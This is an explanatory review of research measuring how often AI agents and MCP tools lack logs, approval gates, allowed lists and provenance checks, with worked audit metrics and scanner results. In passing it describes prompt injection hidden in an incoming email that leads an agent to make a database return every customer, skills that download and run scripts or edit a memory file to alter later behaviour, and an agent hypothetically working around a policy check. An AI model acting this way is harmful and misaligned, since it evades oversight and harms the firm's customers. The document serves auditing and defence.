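# Measuring how often deployed AI agents and their tools lack logs, approval steps and provenance checks

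## What is being measured, and where in an agent system the evidence arises

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions to pursue a goal and carries them out through other software, with little human direction. Agents send messages, edit files, query databases and make payments by calling tools, which are functions that many different developers write and publish. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to count how often agents and tools lack what an investigator needs when an action turns out badly: a record of what the agent did, a step at which a person could have refused the action, and proof of which tool and which caller took part.

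*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind. A firm's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later the recipient complains that it revealed confidential information. Suppose the information was in an attached document. The firm has to find out what happened, whether the system followed the firm's policy, and who or what was responsible.

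Accountability is the ability to judge compliance and assign responsibility after the fact. Auditability makes this possible. A system is auditable when it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to establish what it did, whether that met a stated policy, and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues split auditability into five conditions. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events from the evidence. A firm can pay for an audit of a system that isn't auditable. If its policy requires an employee to approve every outgoing customer document, but its logs have no field for approvals, the auditor's verdict will be "undecidable", meaning that the surviving records can show neither compliance nor violation, and more log entries of the same kind would not change that.

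Monitoring for faults serves a different purpose. An operator watching error rates and response times would not have noticed the email, because every step succeeded. Even monitoring for misconduct may leave no evidence. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) compares it to a messaging application's moderation filter, which can delete a harmful message immediately without anyone keeping a chat log.

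### The path of one tool call

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The employee types a request into a host, the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls to MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools. The host creates a separate component, called a client, to connect to each server. The firm in the example might use one server that it wrote to wrap its customer database and another, from an outside developer, that wraps an email service. It could have found the second in a registry, a public catalogue of servers.

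Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for handling user consent and keeping the full conversation, while each server receives only the part it needs. The email server gets an address, the message text and an attachment, but nothing about the customer query that came before.

Before any tool runs, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, description and accepted arguments, sometimes with tool annotations, optional labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". The host gives this list to the model. When the model selects the email tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the filled-in arguments. The server passes the message to the mail provider, and the result returns to the model by the same route.

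Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that clients log tool use for auditing. Both recommendations use the standards term SHOULD rather than the binding MUST, so an implementer may depart from them with good reason. A host with neither an approval step nor a log can therefore still conform to the protocol.

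A single call can also involve more than one request. The server may reply that it needs further input, such as confirmation of the recipient, and the client then repeats the request with the answer and a new request number. Sending one email can therefore leave two log entries, and an auditor who cannot link them may mistake a single confirmed action for two attempts.

An agent can also act through skills, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) defines as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent loads for a particular task. A skill for sending client reports could tell the agent which records to pull and how to word the email. According to the documentation of the Agent Skills standard, the agent may also run code bundled with the skill. If that code contacts the mail provider directly, there is no `tools/call` request, so the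 email does not appear in the MCP traffic.

For the ordinary route through the email server, evidence could arise at these points:

| Step | Record that could exist | Person who could refuse | What could identify the tool or caller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm installs the email server | Name, version, date | Administrator | Publisher's account, version number |
| Employee instructs the host | Conversation, time | Employee | Employee's login |
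| Host fetches the tool list | Copy of the list as it stood that day | Administrator, if the host flags changes | Server's name and address |
| Model picks the email tool | Tool name, arguments, the person's answer | Employee, before the call leaves the host | Host, model version, any skill in use |
| Server receives the call | Arguments as received, result | Employee, if the server sends a question back | Client's stated name, access credentials |
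| Mail provider delivers the email | Delivery log | Nobody at the firm | Account that the server used |

At least three parties end up with different parts of the record. Chan and colleagues point out that logs on the agent's side are better for understanding how a tool affected the agent, while the tool provider's logs are better for understanding what the tool did. An auditor of the email needs both sets of logs and a way to match them.

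The July 2026 revision of MCP changed how that matching can work. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the revision removed sessions, so every request now stands alone, and it recommends that clients and servers identify themselves on each message (again a SHOULD). It also documents optional trace keys that can link records of the same chain of events across separate logs. However, it deprecates the protocol's own logging feature and recommends ordinary program output or OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software traces, instead. Whether a record exists therefore depends mostly on the software around the protocol.

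Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing authorization systems typically reduce a chain of delegation to one member, usually the most recent caller. In the email example, the mail provider would have only the server's account, with no record of the employee, the agent or the skill.

### Logging, approval gates, allowed lists and provenance checks

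A rate depends heavily on where a study sets the threshold for each of these terms. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) classified the source code of host applications, which required explicit thresholds. It counts an application as logging if, under its default settings, it writes ordinary operational entries about connections to servers, tool calls or errors. Messages meant only for the developers' own debugging do not qualify. This is a low bar for an audit. A host that recorded only "connected to email server" would pass, though an auditor of the leaked document would want the recipient, the attachment and the name of whoever agreed to send it. The broader term for the stored evidence an auditor works from is an audit record, and a log is one kind.

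An approval gate holds a tool call until a person allows or denies it. Majeed and colleagues describe two open-source chat applications, only one of which has an approval gate. ChatMCP shows a dialog before each tool call and waits for the user to allow or cancel it. NextChat sends the model's request straight to the server and writes a log line.

An allowed list is a setting, made in advance, that determines which tools or servers may run. The firm's administrator enables the email server on Monday, and every later email is sent without an approval prompt. The distinction between an allowed list and a gate is not always as clear as their definitions suggest. The desktop application 5ire prompts the user to allow a tool always, never or once. A user who picks "always" turns the gate into an allowed list for that tool. The source code does not show how many users do this.

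A provenance check tests where a tool came from, who published it, and whether it is the version that someone reviewed. The official registry helps with parts of this. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that the registry ties server names to verified GitHub accounts or internet domains, and the registry's FAQ adds that nobody can alter a version's metadata after publication. But the registry stores only descriptions of servers and pointers to their code, and it leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to downstream catalogues. The firm could therefore confirm who published its email server and under what version number even if nobody had examined the code. It would still have to compare the code it runs with the code it approved.

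### Units and rates

"Most agents have no approval gate" could be a statement about products, code repositories, servers, tools, individual calls or organisations, and the correct rate depends on which is counted. In a hypothetical market of ten host applications, three have a gate, so the rate by product is 30%. If those three carry 90 of every 100 tool calls, 90% of calls pass through software with a gate. If users have chosen "always allow" for 70 of those 90, a person answers a prompt for only 20 calls in 100.

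Counting by organisation can instead raise the rate of missing logs. Suppose one host in ten keeps no log, and a firm runs twenty hosts chosen independently. The chance that at least one of them keeps no log is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But the firm's customers care about whether the particular host that sent the email keeps a log.

The published counts differ in this way. Majeed and colleagues sorted 6,990 repositories from one GitHub search into 1,727 host applications, 2,732 servers, and a remainder of developer kits, documentation and irrelevant projects. The servers' logging rate cannot be inferred from the applications' rate. Nian and colleagues report 617 security findings in six open-source projects, but one project could in principle account for most of them. A March 2026 post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project mentions that about 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only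 mode, whereas a study of products would record only that the mode is present.

The sampling frame, the list a study draws from, matters as much as the unit it counts. The official registry does not accept private servers, so a study that sampled from it could include the firm's email server but would miss the one that wraps the customer database, where the leaked information came from. Majeed and colleagues drew from public GitHub repositories, which leaves out commercial products with closed code, and discarded those with fewer than ten stars (users' bookmarks), which removes toy projects.

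### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers have inspected code, read public documentation, probed live servers and analysed usage data. Code is the easiest to examine in bulk. Nian and colleagues suggest that, in the email case, a static scan (automated inspection of code or configuration without running it) could flag that the email skill writes no structured log when it sends, that the customer query has no approval hook, and that no signature or fixed version protects the skill's origin. They add that none of these findings proves a violation will occur. The scan can also report a log as missing when one exists, because the firm may log every outgoing message at its own mail gateway, which the agent's code would not show.

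Closed commercial products need another method because outsiders cannot read their code. Researchers can use public documentation, but this measures what vendors disclose. A vendor that logs every email but publishes nothing about it gets the same mark as one that logs nothing.

Live probing means connecting to a running server and reading its replies. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol requires every server to answer a `server/discover` request with its supported versions, capabilities and identity, so a researcher can query a public server without running any of its tools. A probe of the email server could show which tools it advertises and whether it accepts callers without credentials. Repeated probes could detect silent drift, in which a server keeps its name but changes what it advertises or where it points. Probes could not show whether anyone at the firm approves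 emails in the host's window, because that exchange never reaches the server.

Only usage data can show how often people see a prompt and how they respond. The companies that run agents and tools hold most of this data. Chan and colleagues note that an agent's operator can see all its inputs and outputs by default, while a tool provider sees only the requests to its own service. The data may also not be kept for long. At the time of their paper, some cloud providers were already offering business customers terms with no logging, though Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

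### Origins in the visibility proposals of 2024

The idea that outsiders should be able to trace agents predates MCP. In January 2024 Chan and colleagues defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they assessed three ways to get it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier marks an output as the work of an agent. It could be as simple as a header on a request to an outside service, and could also carry an "agent card" naming the underlying system, its permissions and the people responsible for it. Monitoring and logs would collect more detail for riskier uses. Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption, largely because a log of everything an agent does for someone could reveal much of that person's life.

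In October 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* urged governments to support identifiers and to work with developers on understanding agent behaviour, including through logs. The first counts came from public documentation. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found a published safety policy for 19.4% of 67 agent systems, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) continued this work with 30 widely used products. Safety policies and product listings don't show whether a system kept a record of a given email, and in 2026 other researchers began examining the code.

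## The view that public agent software is not ready to be audited

Nian and colleagues are among the most pessimistic researchers who have examined agent code. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, and that public agent projects widely lack the basic security that trustworthy records depend on. They support this with a definition of what an auditor needs and a scan of six open-source projects. The definition holds up well, but the scan is weaker evidence than its headline figure of 617 findings suggests.

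### What a verdict requires

Suppose the firm whose agent emailed a confidential document wants a verdict that would hold up in a dispute. The verdict would have to state which action was at issue, in what context the agent took it, whether it complied with a given policy, who was responsible, and why anyone should trust the record. Nian and colleagues write these five parts, in order, as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). They derive one dimension of auditability from each part and assign two metrics to each dimension.

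| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate (ACR): share of policy-relevant steps with at least one field in the record. Record fidelity (RF): average share of the needed fields that the record holds, over the covered steps |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC): share of the run's phases visible in the record. Gap burden (GB): total length of the phases that are not visible, in steps or in time |
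| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Structural policy decidability rate (SPDR): share of policies that the record can settle either way. Audit detection latency (ADL): time from a violation until the record makes it determinable |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness (AC): share of policy-relevant steps with a full chain back to the person who started the task. Attribution chain depth (ACD): average number of links recovered |
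| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Integrity strength (IS): 0 for no protection, 1 for append-only, 2 for hash-chained, 3 for signed. Verification cost (VC): time needed to verify the whole record |

Policy-relevant steps can include tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and handoffs between agents, depending on the deployment. A phase is an unbroken run of steps of the same kind. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a fingerprint computed from the previous one, so editing an old entry breaks the links that follow. Adding a digital signature lets an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that wrote it.

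Lifecycle coverage is easy to overlook. Nian and colleagues imagine that the agent first tried to send a different email, ran into a policy check, rewrote the message and got an employee's approval on the second attempt. If the log held only the customer query and the final email, an auditor could not tell whether the agent had sent the email normally or worked around the check. They acknowledge that LPC has its own gap here, because without explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, a phase that never happened looks the same as one that nobody logged.

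Record fidelity depends on which fields a log is required to have, and researchers disagree about that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) leaves reasoning out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and model providers may forbid customers to log it. Nian and colleagues are closer to the second position, since they count actions and not the model's internal states. The same log would score lower on record fidelity under the Singapore recommendation.

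A run counts as auditable when ACR, RF, LPC, SPDR, AC and IS all reach minimum values and GB stays below a maximum. The remaining three metrics describe how slow or expensive an audit would be. Nian and colleagues don't set the thresholds, which they expect to vary with each deployment's risks and regulations. They argue informally, but don't prove, that five dimensions are enough. In their view, other candidates either reduce to these five (ADL already covers timeliness, for example) or, like privacy, limit how a firm may collect evidence.

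### How one missing field blocks a verdict

Policy checkability covers structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check, such as requiring prior approval for a certain tool. Checking a structural policy against an audit record gives a result of "comply", "violate" or "undecidable".

Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable if even one field it needs is absent from the log entries for every step that could have recorded it. Their short proof rests on the fact that deciding the policy requires every needed field to appear somewhere in those entries.

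They describe this as "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the definitions. It matters because developers choose a log's fields once, for all future runs. Since the firm's log has no approval field, no rule about approval can be checked on any run, whether the rule concerns emails, payments or deleted files.

The proposition is slightly too strong for compound rules. For example, a rule might require that an employee approve each email and that each email go to a customer. A log showing an email to someone who isn't a customer proves a violation, even if the log has no approval field. The proof fails here because it relies on every listed field being necessary to establish either compliance or a violation. A firm can mostly avoid the problem by writing one requirement per rule.

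The restriction to structural policies is a bigger limitation. Nian and colleagues give "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer" as an example of a rule outside their framework, and the recipient's complaint about the email is similar. A complete record would let a person read the email and judge the complaint, but it would not make that judgment automatic.

### A worked run of the email agent

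The following hypothetical run has five policy-relevant steps, each with four fields that an auditor would need.

| Step | Fields needed | Fields in the log | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Look up the customer | Tool, customer number, address returned, time | Tool, time | 2/4 |
| 2. Read the report to attach | Tool, file path, file fingerprint, time | Tool, file path, time | 3/4 |
| 3. Employee approves the draft | Approver, decision, draft shown, time | None | Not covered |
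| 4. Send the email | Tool, recipient, attachment, time | All four | 4/4 |
| 5. Update the contact history | Tool, customer number, text written, time | Tool, customer number, time | 3/4 |

Four of the five steps appear in the log, so ACR = 4/5 = 0.80. RF is the average over those four steps, so RF = (2/4 + 3/4 + 4/4 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.75.

The firm has four policies:

| Policy | Fields needed | Result |
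| --- | --- | --- |
| No email leaves outside office hours | Time of sending | Decidable |
| No email carries a file from the restricted folder | File path, attachment | Decidable |
| Reports go only to the customer's address on file | Recipient, address returned | Undecidable |
| An employee approves every report before it leaves | Decision, time of decision | Undecidable |

SPDR is therefore 2/4 = 0.50. The log covers 80% of the actions and settles half of the policies.

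If the developer now adds an approval entry with the approver, the decision and the time, ACR rises to 1 and SPDR to 0.75. RF stays at 0.75 because the new entry also has three of its four fields. The missing field is the draft shown to the approver. Without it, the log can prove that an employee approved something, but not that they approved the email that was sent. *Agent Flight Recorder* would store the prompt the approver saw and use a signature to tie the approver's identity to the specific action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) likewise requires that authorization be bound to the call's arguments.

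The example also shows why neither ACR nor RF is enough alone. If the developer instead deleted the poor entry for step 1 from the original log, RF would rise from 0.75 to 0.83, but ACR would fall to 0.60. A vendor that published only RF could therefore raise its score by logging less.

The run scores lower on the other dimensions. If the log names only the MCP server that ran each call, no chain links the call to the employee, and AC is 0. If the log is an ordinary text file that an administrator can edit, IS is also 0.

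Real logs can have the same gaps. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reports that many of the artifacts it examined contained tool histories, test logs or similar traces, which help developers reproduce a failure. Such a history may show that a message was sent, but not which request authorized the recipient or which policy allowed the message.

### How Agent Audit inspects code

Nian and colleagues did not compute their full set of metrics on any deployed system. Their evidence about public software comes from a static scanner that three of them built and described in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026). The scanner uses 57 rules to look for security flaws in Python agent code and related settings files.

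The central technique is taint tracking, which follows untrusted data through a program to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation. Suppose the email agent's lookup tool takes a customer name from the model and pastes it into a database command. Someone could hide an instruction in an incoming email that leads the model to replace the name with text that makes the database return every customer. The scanner marks the tool's input as tainted, traces it through the function, and checks whether it reaches the database command without first being made safe.

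The scanner treats the tool boundary, where the model's output enters ordinary code, as especially risky. A finding inside a function the developer has marked as an agent tool starts with a confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 elsewhere. If the code sanitizes the input, the scanner multiplies the confidence by 0.20. This lowers a finding in a tool function to 0.18, below the 0.30 cutoff, so the scanner suppresses it as a likely false alarm. Tracking stops at the edge of each function, so the scanner can miss a lookup tool that passes the name to a separate helper, which then runs the command.

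A second component parses the files in which hosts list their MCP servers. It flags servers that come from unverified sources, lack authentication or have access to too much of the file system. It can also compare a server's tools with a saved baseline to check for unannounced changes. To find exposed credentials, the scanner searches for more than 40 patterns typical of keys and passwords, then discards strings that are too regular to be real secrets, such as placeholders. It assigns lower confidence to matches in test and example files.

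Zhang and colleagues' scanner found 40 of the 42 known vulnerabilities in a benchmark and raised six false alarms. Semgrep and Bandit, two general-purpose scanners, found 10 and 11 with no false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also built the benchmark, so it is a favourable test for their scanner.

### What the scans found

Nian and colleagues take their main figures from an archived scan of OpenHands, SWE-agent, Gorilla, Generative Agents, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scanner reported 617 findings, rated 269 of them (44%) critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of all findings were "tool misuse", a category from a list of agent risks by the security organisation OWASP. Here it means that a tool function accepts input from the model without checking it.

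Several of these projects are research code. Generative Agents simulates human behaviour, and MLAgentBench tests how well agents run machine-learning experiments. Neither was likely to be in business use, such as emailing a firm's customers. One project can also account for most of the findings in such a total. A copy of the *agent-audit* README lists a separate scan of nine targets, in which the agent framework crewAI accounts for 155 of 292 findings and a project named "damn-vulnerable-llm-agent" accounts for four.

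Some of the 617 are probably false positives. The six-project scan used version 0.15.1, and according to the same README, version 0.16 cut false positives by 79%. When Nian and colleagues later scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with version 0.18.2, the tool classified 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives. Most of these reflected broad privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose. Nian and colleagues list 31 of the remaining 65 as confirmed.

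The scanner's largest run covered 18,899 skills on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw. The *agent-audit* project page reports 13,947 findings from March 2026, 1,996 of them in the most severe tier. The scanner flagged 46.6% of skills that contain scripts and 16.8% of those that don't. Another copy of the page calls the same findings "vulnerabilities", a stronger claim. The README lists precision, the share of findings that are real, as 80% for this set, so about 2,800 of the findings would be false.

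The ClawHub run shows that the scanner works on a whole registry and finds more to flag in skills with code. That may be partly because a script gives a code scanner more to match. The run doesn't show how many skills are dangerous, since one skill can produce many findings and other scanners might disagree. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues compared three other scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner. The run's published totals also don't give the number of skills that act without leaving a log.

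### From security flaws to missing evidence

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the 617 findings measure security, not auditability. They call the findings a lower bound by proxy because they consider security a prerequisite for trustworthy records. They argue that a tool that accepts unchecked input cannot produce a trustworthy record of its actions, and that a system whose agents don't authenticate each other cannot support claims about responsibility.

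This reasoning is sound for some flaws. An attacker who can run commands on the agent's machine may be able to rewrite a log stored there. In the OpenClaw scan, one skill definition downloaded a script from an outside source and ran it immediately. The agent's log might show the download command but not what the script did. Another skill contained instructions for the agent to edit a memory file that shapes its behaviour in later sessions, so an attacker could change that behaviour without leaving an obvious trace.

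Many other flaws don't imply that a tool can't be audited. Suppose the lookup tool has the database flaw described above but copies every command, in full, to a protected log on another machine. If an attacker exploits the flaw, an auditor can still read exactly what happened. Another tool might have no security flaws and keep no log. A count of security findings is therefore a lower bound on the number of audit gaps only if each finding is itself an audit gap, and an unchecked input usually isn't one.

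Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) based their source-code audit in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* on a standard list of threats, but left out repudiation, where someone can deny an action because no reliable record proves it. They considered the integrity of audit logs "orthogonal" to the coding flaws they were looking for.

Agent Audit could supply more direct evidence. The rule list on the *Agent Audit* package page includes "Missing Human-in-the-Loop" and "Unpinned MCP Server Package", which closely match missing approval gates and missing provenance checks. The list has no rule named for missing logs, although agent-audit's *Security linting for AI agents* mentions a check for absent monitoring. Nian and colleagues group their results by OWASP category, so the headline figures don't show how often the approval and version rules fired. *Hearsay* (2026) takes a more direct approach,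 scoring agent frameworks on whether a tamper-evident record is present, partial or absent.

Their best reply is that they deliberately ask a weaker question, which is whether developers have done basic security work. Developers who have not done it probably have not done the harder work of building signed logs and complete responsibility chains either. That is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require measuring security and logging in the same projects, which they did not do. They list predicting audit gaps directly from code as an open problem. They also acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and from open-source systems, and that they never carried out a complete audit. Their tools are open source, and they invite others to repeat the work.

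The case for auditability is convincing, and it doesn't depend on what the scan found. Nian and colleagues answer critics who think ordinary monitoring dashboards are enough by pointing out that a dashboard can omit approvals and callers. Other critics would rather block harmful actions than investigate them later, but a firm still needs to explain why it blocked an action, or who overrode the block. Better-behaved models would not remove the need for auditability either, because tools, skills and outside services change after deployment.

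### The cost of better records

Nian and colleagues also answer the objection that keeping good records is too burdensome. They cite as evidence Aegis, another of the group's tools, which checks each tool call after the model chooses it and before it runs. Aegis extracts the text from the call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the firm's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and in every case writes a signed, hash-chained record.

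Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The email run has four tool calls, so Aegis would add about 33 milliseconds, too little for an employee to notice. Logging need account for very little of that delay. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds similar checks into an operating system, reports 0.73 microseconds for a hash-chained audit entry, less than a ten-thousandth of Aegis's median delay per call.

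In the same evaluation, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that its developers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. A firm whose agents make 1,000 harmless calls a day could expect about 12 false alarms, and the staff time spent on them would cost more than the computing. The 8.3-millisecond figure also excludes the wait for a person to approve a call, the storage, and the work of deciding what private data the log may hold. A firm that refuses to let any call proceed unrecorded also faces outages, and *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines such a rule.

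The result still refutes the claim that records would make agents too slow, but it doesn't show that Aegis records everything an auditor needs. Aegis captures the immediate caller and the session, but only part of the chain behind them. It also captures only the calls that pass through it, so it could miss an email that a skill's own script sends. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) builds on the five dimensions but proposes that the basic unit of trust be a certificate produced when the agent's action is decided, rather than a record assembled afterwards.

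Nian and colleagues offer a partial remedy for missing logs. Their implicit execution tracing adds a hidden statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words, which lets an auditor with the right key identify which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly, although Nian and colleagues give about 95% on their project page. With all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives they tested. The method cannot recover an approval that nobody recorded. Nor can signing an old log, because the signature proves only that nobody has changed the log since it was signed.

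### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a short form for developers to disclose what their systems record. It is modelled on the "model cards" that accompany many AI models, and has one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about missing logs. They filled in a partial card for Aegis. The last column gives the answers for the original log in the worked email run.

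| Question | Aegis | Email agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What actions does the system record? | Tool calls with arguments, output, time and policy decision | Four of five steps, some without key fields |
| Which phases does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls; not delegation | No approval phase |
| What policies can an auditor check mechanically? | Configurable structural rules | Two of four |
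| What responsibility chain is available? | Immediate caller and session; the rest is partial | Only the MCP server |
| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain (level 3) | Nothing (level 0) |
| What happens when logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | The firm would have to ask the mail provider |

They want papers that claim an agent is safe or ready for deployment to include the card, and benchmarks to require it alongside performance scores. Agent frameworks could fill in part of it automatically from their settings. Skill registries could reject skills that lack provenance information.

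Filling in the card would have taken perhaps an hour and revealed the email agent's missing approval record before anyone complained. But the card requires only a description, not evidence, so a developer can fill it in wrongly without anyone noticing. If developers published the complete log of one test run with each card, outsiders could check the answers and calculate ACR, RF and SPDR themselves.

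## The view that logging is common and approval is the missing control

Majeed and colleagues counted logs and approval gates directly in the source code of 1,723 host applications, instead of inferring their absence from security flaws. They found that 90.8% of the hosts log something about their use of MCP, but only 37.2% have an approval gate. On this view, an investigator will usually find some trace of an agent's activity, but most hosts lack a step at which a person could have stopped it. The approval figure is good evidence about open-source hosts, but the logging figure is easy to misread because a host could pass the test without recording any tool calls.

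Majeed and colleagues compare MCP servers with ordinary software libraries. A program calls a library at points its developers wrote into the code, so a reviewer can find every call before the program runs. With an MCP server, the model picks the tool while the application is running. The researchers conclude that the tool call is the only place left to intervene. That is a little too strong, since a firm could also restrict what its email server's account may do. But a prompt in the host is the most direct way to show a person a particular email before it is sent.

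### Finding the applications

*A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (Toeppe and Barrak, 2026) presents a collection of 2,297 repositories. Majeed and colleagues inspected the collection and found that its labels did not reliably separate hosts from other software. Google's Gemini CLI, which is a host, had the same label, "both" (client and server), as the official Python developer kit and an IBM repository that only lists IBM's servers.

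They therefore ran their own search, with 46 queries. Seventeen searched repositories' names, descriptions and introductory README files for phrases such as "MCP Host". The other 29 searched the code for signs of a client, such as `StdioClientTransport`, a component that connects a host to a server on the same machine. The queries returned 21,355 repositories. They then removed duplicates and any repository with fewer than ten stars, less than 10 kilobytes of content or no update since January 2024. This left 6,994 repositories, four of which disappeared before they could copy them.

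Most of these repositories were not hosts. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 68 and found only 21 hosts. Hosts, servers and developer kits share the same MCP components, so no keyword rule could sort them, and the researchers used a language model, GPT-5, to classify them. It read each repository's README and the files with the most MCP code. It classified 65 of the 68 hand-labelled repositories correctly. It never mislabelled anything else as a host, but it missed two of the 21 hosts. Missed hosts would distort the results only if their controls differ from those of the hosts it found.

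### The criteria for each control

Majeed and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen applications to decide what to count, and grouped the controls they saw. New categories stopped appearing after about 30 applications. Two researchers independently labelled 29 of the applications, and their agreement was 0.82 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The final list has three controls, and an application can have any combination of them.

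| Control | What the code had to show | Applications with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging | Output at INFO level, under default settings, for at least part of the MCP lifecycle | 1,557 of 1,714 (90.8%) |
| Allowed list | A check at run time that can reject or skip a server or tool, based on a setting the user controls | 1,325 of 1,717 (77.2%) |
| Approval gate | A step that clearly blocks the tool from running until the user responds | 638 of 1,714 (37.2%) |

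Programs commonly log ordinary operational messages at the INFO level. The MCP lifecycle covers connecting to a server, calling its tools and handling errors.

The test refers to tool calls in the taxonomy but to tool *registration* (the point at which the host learns which tools exist) in the instruction to the classifying model. The share of hosts that log every call could therefore be well below 90.8%, and Majeed and colleagues do not report that share.

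The code they print shows that NextChat, the chat application without a gate, passes the logging check by recording the words "Executing request for" and the identifier of the client connection before it runs a tool. If the firm's agent ran on such a host, an auditor could learn from this line that a request went to the email server, but not who the recipient was or what was attached.

ChatMCP has all three controls. It shows an approval dialog that the user cannot dismiss without choosing, logs connections and tool calls, and lets users switch off whole servers or single tools.

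### How the classifier read the code

A repository can contain thousands of files, so a program first ranked them by how often they contained words such as "approval", "permission" and "logging", and gave priority to files that mentioned MCP. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then received up to 20 files, each cut to 20,000 characters, and labelled each control "yes", "no" or "unsure". In a trial on ten repositories, the model missed decisive evidence when the limit was lowered to ten files.

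The same thing can happen with 20 files. Approval dialogs are often in general interface code, far from anything named after MCP. If the dialog's file isn't among the top 20, the model may answer no, which would make approval gates look rarer than they are.

The model returned "unsure" on at least one question for 529 repositories, including questions about configuration, and Majeed and colleagues resolved 471 of these. The model's overall accuracy was 98.3% on the 50 applications they had labelled by hand, but they had also used those 50 to build the taxonomy. A second check on 30 randomly chosen applications is therefore more informative. It found an overall accuracy of 96.5%, and 93.1% on the question with the lowest accuracy. Errors of that size could move a rate by several points but could not close a gap of more than 50 points between logging and approval.

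### Which controls occur together

For 1,703 applications, Majeed and colleagues had an answer on all three controls.

| Combination | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Log, allowed list and approval gate | 32.3% |
| Log and allowed list, no gate | 40.0% |
| Log only | 16.4% |
| None of the three | 3.5% |
| All other combinations | About 8% |

The most common arrangement is a log and a list without a gate. If the firm's host is one of these, the last human decision about the leaked document may have been the administrator's decision to enable the email server. The 20.0% of applications with neither a list nor a gate have either only a log or none of the three controls. In those applications, the model's request is enough to run any connected tool, whether the request comes from the employee's instructions or from text that an attacker hid in an incoming email.

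About 45% of the applications with an allowed list also have a gate, against about 12% of those without a list. This suggests that some developers take oversight seriously and build both, while others build neither, though project size could also explain the pattern. Majeed and colleagues infer something slightly different, that most developers who add controls would rather have users set limits in advance than interrupt them. But if developers saw lists as a replacement for gates, gates should be less common in applications with lists.

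The published rates, including the 37.2%, pool three kinds of application. AI assistants that people use directly make up 68.7% of the sample, tools for developers who build or test MCP systems make up 21.6%, and applications that manage or relay connections to servers, where a prompt may make little sense, make up 9.7%. Even if every gate belonged to an assistant, only about 54% of assistants would have one.

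The second feature has the opposite effect. The logging test checks default settings, but the approval test checks only whether the code contains a gate, which may be off until someone turns it on. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 32 of 41 popular hosts and developer kits had no approval step by default.

Either figure falls well short of what the Model Context Protocol recommends. Under its specification, applications should ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent accidental or malicious data leaks. In the email case, that would have meant showing the employee the attachment. A list of allowed tools arguably lets people deny a tool already, but it does not provide the confirmation prompts that the specification also calls for.

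### Compatibility with the bleaker reading

Nian and colleagues present their scan of six projects under a heading that calls the public default "audit-blind", by which they mean that the records cannot support a verdict. The 90.8% would refute a claim that agent software keeps no records, at least for MCP hosts, but it doesn't refute this one, because a log can exist and still be inadequate for reaching a verdict.

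For example, a host that wrote only NextChat's log line would count towards the 90.8%, but at least three of the four email policies in the worked run would be undecidable, because the line does not record the attachment, recipient or approval.

Nor do the two headline numbers conflict, since the 617 findings are security flaws and the 90.8% is the share of applications that log.

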